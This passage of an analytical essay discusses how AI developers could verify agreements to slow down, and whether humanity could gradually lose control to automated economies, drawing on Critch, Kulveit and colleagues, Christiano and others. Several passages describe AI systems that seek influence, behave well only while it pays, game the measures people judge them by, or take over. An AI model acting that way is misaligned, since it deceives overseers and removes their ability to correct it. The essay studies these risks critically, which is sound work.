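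Liability could push developers to reduce some of the risks that customers miss. California, for example, sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in. But the threat of a lawsuit is weakest against disasters large enough to bankrupt the company. Anthropic has relied on these rewards more openly than any of its rivals, but it still decided in February that it could not promise to pause alone.

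### Checking that everyone keeps to an agreement

An agreement to slow down works only if each developer can find out soon enough that another has broken it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer gains 3 units a month by secretly carrying on. Once the others find out, the agreement collapses and that developer loses 1 unit a month for the next two years, or 24 in all. Cheating is therefore worthwhile only if it stays secret for more than eight months, so an inspection every three months would probably prevent it. If AI doubles the speed of research and the gain rises to 6 units a month, the threshold falls to four months. An inspection schedule that works today may therefore be too slow in a year. If a short lead were enough to win the race, no later punishment would deter anyone, and inspectors would have to prevent cheating instead of detecting it.

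Inspectors also need something definite to check. A rule against training a model that is "too dangerous" leaves everything to judgement. Perplexity is more definite, but according to Larsen and colleagues, Pachocki himself listed the difficulty of comparing it across companies as one of its weaknesses. Companies divide text into different pieces and test on different material. An inspector could partly solve this by running every company's model on the same secret text and adjusting for the length of the pieces. A limit on computing power would probably be easier to check from outside, since large data centres are hard to hide. But a developer that finds a more efficient training method can build a stronger model with the same computers, and gains in efficiency seem to account for much of the recent acceleration.

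A waiting period would be even harder to check, because engineers could breach it by using a model inside their own company. Checking would require records of which models the staff used and for what. Evaluators with access like an employee's could inspect these records, and Anthropic has begun working with some such evaluators. But if the company can redact whatever might help a competitor, as Anthropic did with METR's evidence, rivals can't verify the result themselves and have to trust the evaluator.

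Some disclosure is possible despite competition. OpenAI published its perplexity figures, although Pachocki admitted that doing so "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*), and Kaplan published Anthropic's within weeks. Judging by the 2013 model, such openness could make the race more dangerous without an agreement. It might be safer to give the details to a trusted inspector, who would tell the other companies only whether each one had kept within the limits.

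An inspector's findings also need consequences. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect California's choices in carrying out the law to affect AI governance well beyond the state. However, the law does little to stop a developer from weakening its framework when a rival gets ahead, because the developer may rewrite it as long as it publishes the change and its reasons. The fines are also small compared with the cost of training a leading model.

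## Whole economies: the argument that people could lose control gradually

In the cases described so far, somebody eventually stopped the system. Knight's staff disconnected their router, and aviation authorities grounded the 737 MAX. Some researchers argue that a whole society could lose this ability without any dramatic failure, because people would come to depend too heavily on automated firms and institutions to switch them off. Nobody has seen this happen, so these researchers rely on stories, historical comparisons and reasoning about incentives.

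### The production web

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, presents one influential version of the argument. His story begins with software that helps managers make more profitable decisions. It soon does most of the managers' work, and companies that don't use it fall behind. Mostly automated companies in construction, utilities and other industries begin to trade with each other, until together they can make almost anything without outside suppliers. They replace their workers, who receive generous pensions, and sell goods very cheaply. Critch calls this network the production web.

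Regulators lose track of what the companies are doing because the companies pay each other in digital currencies that leave little for people to audit. Lawsuits don't help much, since competition law focuses on harm to consumers and consumers are getting bargains. Even the companies' boards can't tell whether the companies still serve people. By the time everyone agrees that they don't, the factories are well defended and supply people's basic needs, so nobody can shut them down. The companies gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water, and humanity dies out.

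Critch then changes the details, but the ending is the same each time. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate too, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. Some countries attract the companies with looser rules, and their economies boom. Stricter countries have to relax their rules or lose influence. By then, governments could shut down the production web only by fighting a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them.

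Critch compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front. Similarly, he argues, competition would keep pushing people out of the economy whichever firm took each step. Making one company's AI safe, or closing one company, would not be enough, just as replacing the managers does not solve the two-firm game. Critch would also try to reduce the competitive pressure. He points out that persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere can be easier than persuading one member.

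Critch wrote all of these versions and kept the competitive pressure in each, so they don't test his claim. They do show that the argument doesn't depend on which jobs are automated first. One reader objected that Critch assumes firms always make the most efficient change. Large firms can stay inefficient for years, and customers may dislike what automation does to a service. These factors would probably slow the process, but they would stop it only if enough of the economy could stay inefficient indefinitely.

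### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give a more general reason why institutions might stop serving people. Their argument has six claims:

1. Economies, governments and cultures mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees this.
2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because these institutions need human work and thought.
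3. If AI takes over that work, people lose some of both kinds of influence.
4. Institutions already reward some harmful behaviour, and AI systems may be better at earning those rewards.
5. Institutions affect each other, so trouble in one can make the others worse, as when a company uses its profits to influence laws.
6. If several institutions drift away from what people want, people could permanently lose the ability to command resources or influence events, and perhaps even to stay alive.

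The second claim, which is the most original, is that people have some control over economies, governments and cultures because all three need people to take part. Companies that need workers have to pay them, and workers help decide what other companies make by spending their wages. Labour has received about 60% of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Even a dictator needs people to run the security forces. Ideologies that ruin the communities that believe in them have tended to disappear with those communities, but they might last longer if AI systems could spread them.

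People could lose influence while getting richer. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and people receive 60 of them. Later it produces 1,000 and they receive 120, mostly through shares and government benefits. Their income has doubled, but their share of spending has dropped from 60% to 12%, so companies have much less reason to make what people want. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute when people can't meet their basic needs. If AI companies bid up the prices of land and energy to four times their old levels, people with twice the income can buy only half as much of each.

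The best historical evidence comes from rentier states, which get most of their income from sources such as oil instead of taxes on their citizens' work. Kulveit and colleagues argue that such governments can ignore most citizens and buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. Saudi Arabia and Oman are better examples of relative disempowerment than of poverty, because oil money has made many of their citizens fairly prosperous while giving them little say in government. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for taxing the use of AI, is therefore wrong to include these two countries when it says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in "abject poverty".

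Norway also has plenty of oil revenue, but it was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. So a government with the means to ignore its citizens doesn't always do so, especially if strong institutions come first. This supports the paper's advice to pass the tax before governments lose their reason to care about workers. But the tax would also make governments depend on AI revenue, which is what Kulveit and colleagues worry about.

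They see the same problem with government support for people whose work AI has replaced. The payments would restore people's income, but people would then rely on a government that no longer needed them. Voters could still remove that government, so they wouldn't be powerless, but they would have less to fall back on if elections stopped working.

The argument depends largely on whether AI replaces most human work. In *The AI Labor Debate*, Tawil (2026) writes that AI could hollow out jobs, change them gradually, create new ones, or do all three at once. Kulveit and colleagues argue that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to move into more complex work, whereas AI may eventually do nearly all mental work better than people. That is plausible, but if people keep a large share of the work that matters, they also keep much of their influence.

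People could also lose influence before they lose their jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) expects workers to compete first against teams of people working with AI assistants. If those teams win because they are more efficient, but their work reflects their human members' values less and less, important decisions could drift away from what people want even while people still hold every job.

### Sudden collapse after a slow decline

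Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, described two related dangers in *What failure looks like* (2019). The first is that AI is best at pursuing goals that are easy to measure. A police force can reduce reported crime by preventing crime or by discouraging people from reporting it, and a powerful AI system told to lower the figure might find many ways to discourage reporting. People would notice some of these problems and choose better measures. But as the systems became more complex, people would need AI to notice the problems and choose the measures, and that AI would also be pursuing something measurable.

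Christiano's scenario adds a reason why people might not act. People in the production web eventually see that something is wrong, but in Christiano's scenario AI may have learned to improve the figures they would use to judge, and there may never be a moment when most people agree that things have gone wrong.

Christiano's second danger, unlike the production web, depends on a technical failure. Training might produce AI systems that seek influence and behave well only while doing so helps them get it. During a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack, some of them might stop cooperating, and the disruption could make other automated systems fail in a cascade. He thinks people could survive such a failure only by deliberately reducing their dependence on fragile machines beforehand, which might be very expensive.

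Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, also expects a slow decline to end suddenly, but none of the AI systems involved has to seek power. She contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, with an "accumulative" one. In the second kind, many smaller harms, including manipulation, surveillance, cyberattacks and lost jobs, weaken society until a modest shock causes a collapse it can't recover from. Ohio's grid was in a similar state on the afternoon of the 2003 blackout, when no line was overloaded but the grid could not survive one more failure.

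Engineers could calculate how much spare capacity the grid had left, but nobody knows how to do this for a society, or whether a loss of trust in the news adds to the damage from a cyberattack. Kasirzadeh leaves locating the critical threshold to other work. Her argument is a good reason to take the combined effect of small harms seriously, but it can't yet be used to estimate how close a collapse is. The blackout also ended within days, so it doesn't explain how a collapse could be impossible to recover from.

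### How dependence becomes lock-in

All these accounts depend on there being a point after which people can't go back. An invented example shows how people might reach it. A distributor supplies all of a region's food, 100 tonnes a day, and shops and homes hold another 300 tonnes. When the distributor first lets software plan its orders and routes, its staff can still deliver 60% of the normal amount without it. Over the years, planners retire, suppliers stop taking orders by phone and drivers forget the routes, until the staff can deliver only 10% of the normal amount without the software.

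The table shows what happens if the distributor has to switch off the software for seven days.

| Manual fallback | Delivered | Taken from stocks | Missing | How long stocks last |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 420 tonnes | 280 tonnes | 0 | 7.5 days |
| 30% | 210 tonnes | 300 tonnes | 190 tonnes | 4.3 days |
| 10% | 70 tonnes | 300 tonnes | 330 tonnes | 3.3 days |

At 60%, the shutdown costs the distributor money but nobody goes hungry. At 10%, the region is short of almost half a week's food, and from the fifth day it gets only a tenth of what it needs.

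If the region has S days of food in stock and the fallback can deliver a fraction f of the normal amount, the stocks last S/(1 − f) days. With three days of stock, a week-long shutdown causes a shortage if the fallback can deliver less than about 57% of the normal amount. The fallback drops below that level almost at once, when the distributor has lost only a few of its planners and nothing seems to have changed. Early losses in the fallback's capacity also shorten the longest safe shutdown the most. A drop from 60% to 50% shortens it by a day and a half, while a drop from 20% to 10% shortens it by less than half a day.

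The distributor has a financial reason to let this happen. Suppose the full fallback costs $2 million a year and a week-long shutdown is likely once in 50 years. If a shutdown would cost the distributor $20 million, preventing it is worth at most $0.4 million a year to the company, so it saves money by letting the fallback go. If the resulting shortage would cost the region $200 million, the fallback could be worth up to $4 million a year to its residents. A competitor that dropped its fallback would put further pressure on the distributor, and buying food from that competitor in an emergency would not help if both companies used the same software or cloud supplier.

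If a regulator discovered a serious fault in the software, the old fallback would let it order the distributor to switch the software off that day. With the new fallback, that order would cause a shortage, so the regulator would probably let the software run while someone looked for a repair. After a narrow escape, the distributor might also buy a second automated system as a backup instead of hiring planners. Critch thinks tight coupling tends to grow this way because people often patch the problems it causes with more tight coupling.

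The region isn't permanently trapped, though. The distributor could train new planners and build up stocks while the software kept running, then switch it off two years later. So dependence alone isn't enough for the gradual argument. It also requires that nobody is willing to pay for the rebuilding, or that someone can prevent it. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Christiano describes a world in which both are true. People have no alternative to a system much more powerful than they are, the system could stop them, and almost everyone "doing anything in the world", including the AI systems, opposes going back.

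### Whether AI that serves its owners would prevent this

Christiano did not accept Critch's story. In the discussion that followed it, he asked why a company would go on producing things nobody wanted if its AI really served the shareholders. Competition might force the company to automate, trade and invest as efficiently as possible, he argued, but the shareholders could still decide what to do with the proceeds. If food became scarce, their AI would work as hard to get food as it did to build factories. It would also have every reason to warn the board about where things were heading.

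Critch replied that AI can serve its owners well without doing so perfectly. In his account, an AI chief executive at first checks regularly with the board, but the meetings slow the company down. The board tells the AI to stop consulting it, knowing that some decisions will be worse. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but none can make that happen. The AI is following instructions, and the failure is in the bargaining between companies.

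Critch warns against treating "almost perfect" as "perfect", and a simple calculation illustrates the difference. If an AI executive decides as its board would wish 99.99% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it has only a 37% chance of getting 10,000 decisions in a row right. But most mistakes are small and don't all push in the same direction, so the calculation doesn't show that the company will drift steadily away from what its owners want.

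Christiano answered that an AI that keeps its board content while moving further and further from what the board wants is a standard example of a badly aligned system. He and Critch therefore disagree partly about words and partly about what to work on. Christiano would fix the AI, while Critch would put more effort into helping companies and countries reach agreements.

The outcome may depend on how much it costs a company to look after people. Suppose two companies start at the same size. The first reinvests everything and grows 20% a year, while the second spends a little on people and grows 19%. After ten years the first is only 9% larger. If looking after people cut the second company's growth to 10%, the first would be 2.4 times as large. Critch agrees that the cost would be tiny in the long run, but he thinks ruthless companies could gain a decisive lead early on. Even at 10% growth,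 the second company would be 2.6 times its original size after ten years. It would be in danger only if the first could outbid it for something essential or take its property.

Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, doubted that governments would stand by. He argued that a few powerful states control most of the world's military force, and that they already regulate companies over much smaller dangers than human extinction. If their AI advisers were honest, leaders would learn what was coming, and there are few enough of these states that they could negotiate with each other. Shulman conceded that the United States and China might still knowingly take enormous risks.

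Christiano's objection is strong against the idea that honest, capable AI would let its owners starve, but it is less reassuring about people who own nothing. A company can serve its shareholders faithfully while everyone else loses their wages and influence. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that even the owners would be secure. They cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that the English landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution with most of the wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that a higher share price doesn't always benefit shareholders, since a company can raise it by polluting the place where they live.

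In 2021 Critch estimated a 10% or greater chance that, this century, competing societies would give up control until humanity died out. By 2024, according to Kulveit and colleagues, he thought there was about a 50% chance that people would gradually hand control to AI and die out as a result. The two estimates describe slightly different events, and both are personal judgements that nobody can check against past cases.

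### Resistance and the speed of change

The most detailed criticism of gradual scenarios is *Why do we need social singularity?* by the Czech philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026). He finds that the feedback loops described by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues only ever make things worse. In his view, these accounts leave out the people who would notice, organise and fight back. The Luddites smashed textile machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the Luddites were.

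Jedlička also expects countries to follow different paths. The European Union has stronger protections for workers, China's government keeps tight control of its companies, and the United States leaves more to the market. The "global and permanent" loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe would have to happen in all of them. Fear of advanced AI could also change its development before the technology arrives. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity", a break in society that people bring about because they expect a break in technology.

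This usefully corrects stories in which the public does nothing, but resistance can fail. Jedlička admits that the machine-breakers' direct effect was often short-lived, and that a government which defeats an uprising may be stronger afterwards. He also expects "AI-loyalists", people whose income depends on AI, to defend it, which would make reliance on AI harder to reverse. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss revolt briefly, and think automated surveillance and policing could prevent it. If so, resistance would have to come early, while governments still needed people to enforce their orders.

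Differences between countries help in a more practical way, because a country that keeps people in important jobs preserves skills that others may need later and gives them a working example to copy. Kulveit and colleagues fear that such countries would become poorer and weaker than those that automated everything. Whether this happens depends, as with companies, on how large the cost is. A country that grows slightly more slowly may be able to protect itself for a long time, especially if it has allies.

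Companies and governments may also adopt AI more slowly than they do in the production web, which would give people more time to act. But slower change is not necessarily easier to reverse. The food distributor's fallback might take 20 years to shrink instead of five, and it would still end up at 10% unless somebody paid to maintain it. Jedlička similarly argues that sunk costs and established routines can make an early technological choice hard to undo, even if it was never the best one.

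### Who would act in time

Governments can still stop a leading AI model. In 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disabled both for every customer within hours, according to Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*. Noema treats the episode as a sign that institutions can't keep up with AI. Customers could presumably go back to older models or other suppliers. An order to switch off every advanced model at once would be much harder to carry out, and increasingly so as more businesses come to rely on these models.

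Voters may get little warning before automation lowers their wages. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model in which wages rise during the early years of automation, because people are still needed for the remaining tasks, and then collapse before AI can do everything. In those early years, higher pay and cheaper goods would be evidence that automation was going well. A politician who wanted to slow it down would be asking people to give up those gains to avoid a collapse in wages they had seen no sign of.

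Owners can more easily find out what their companies' AI is doing, but they earn more by letting it continue. They might act if they expected to lose control of their own property. They are less likely to pay for a fallback that mainly protects other people, for the same reason that the distributor didn't pay for one.

This leaves much of the work to regulators, who are often slow. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* criticised the Anthropic chief executive for wanting to begin with transparency laws and add stricter rules later, even though he expected powerful AI within one or two years. Amodei has since proposed binding rules for the leading developers. But those rules would cover how companies build AI, so a food distributor that let its fallback disappear would not break them.

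Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much influence people still have, for example by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes and how much of the economy's output it produces. They also propose requiring human oversight of critical decisions and taxing AI revenue to support human work. They admit that limits on AI would mostly be stopgaps, because the more such limits cost, the more companies gain by evading them. They write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for preventing gradual disempowerment.

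A simpler and more useful measure of lock-in would be how much the suppliers of food, power, water and payments could deliver for a week without their automation. A regulator could ask them for this figure and make them prove it in a drill, without needing to know whether the AI was well aligned or how fast AI will improve. The result would show whether the regulator could still order a shutdown without causing unacceptable shortages, and a falling figure would give several years' warning that it was losing that option. Drills cost money and disrupt customers, but if the law required them, a company's competitors would at least have to run them too.

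Such drills would do little about lost wages, or about a government that no longer needed its citizens. The gradual argument seems strongest as an account of how particular services could become too important to switch off, since ordinary cost-cutting is enough to cause that. It is weaker as a prediction that people everywhere will lose control for good, because that requires AI to replace most human work, owners and governments to keep failing to agree, and resistance to fail in every major country.

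### Choosing to give up control

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that delegating decisions doesn't by itself disempower people. They may still have the right to decide, a replacement for the system, and institutions that can change the arrangement. For example, a passenger in a driverless car has delegated the driving but can take another car tomorrow. Disempowerment becomes permanent only when there is no realistic way to restore people's influence.

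A city would find it much harder to return to human drivers once nobody there had driven for 20 years and automated lorries brought all its food. It would have handed over one task at a time, without anyone voting to let AI govern anything. Kulveit and colleagues worry about this kind of handover, in which people never choose the overall result.

A deliberate handover could also go too far. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) summarises three kinds of disempowerment described by the philosopher Adam Bales. AI systems could rule over people, make people less able to get what they want, or play the main part in deciding humanity's future. People might agree to the third and live comfortably under it. But a company's employees, or even a country's voters, can't consent on behalf of everyone else, and the next generation might want to decide for itself.

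The case for handing decisions to AI is that it might make them better. Suppose it has a 90% chance of deciding better, which would gain a society 10 units a year, and a 10% chance of deciding badly, which would lose it 50 a year. Over 20 years, an irreversible handover is worth 80 units on average (0.9 × 200 − 0.1 × 1,000). If people can take the decisions back after one bad year, the handover is worth 175 (0.9 × 200 − 0.1 × 50). If the chance that the AI decides well is only 80%, the irreversible handover loses 40 on average, while the reversible one still gains 150.

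So even someone who trusts AI a great deal should want people to be able to take over again. In the first case, keeping enough people trained and equipped to do so would be worth up to 95 units over the 20 years, or almost 5 a year. The calculation assumes that people would notice within a year that the AI was deciding badly. If it had learned to make the figures look good, as Christiano fears, they might take much longer.
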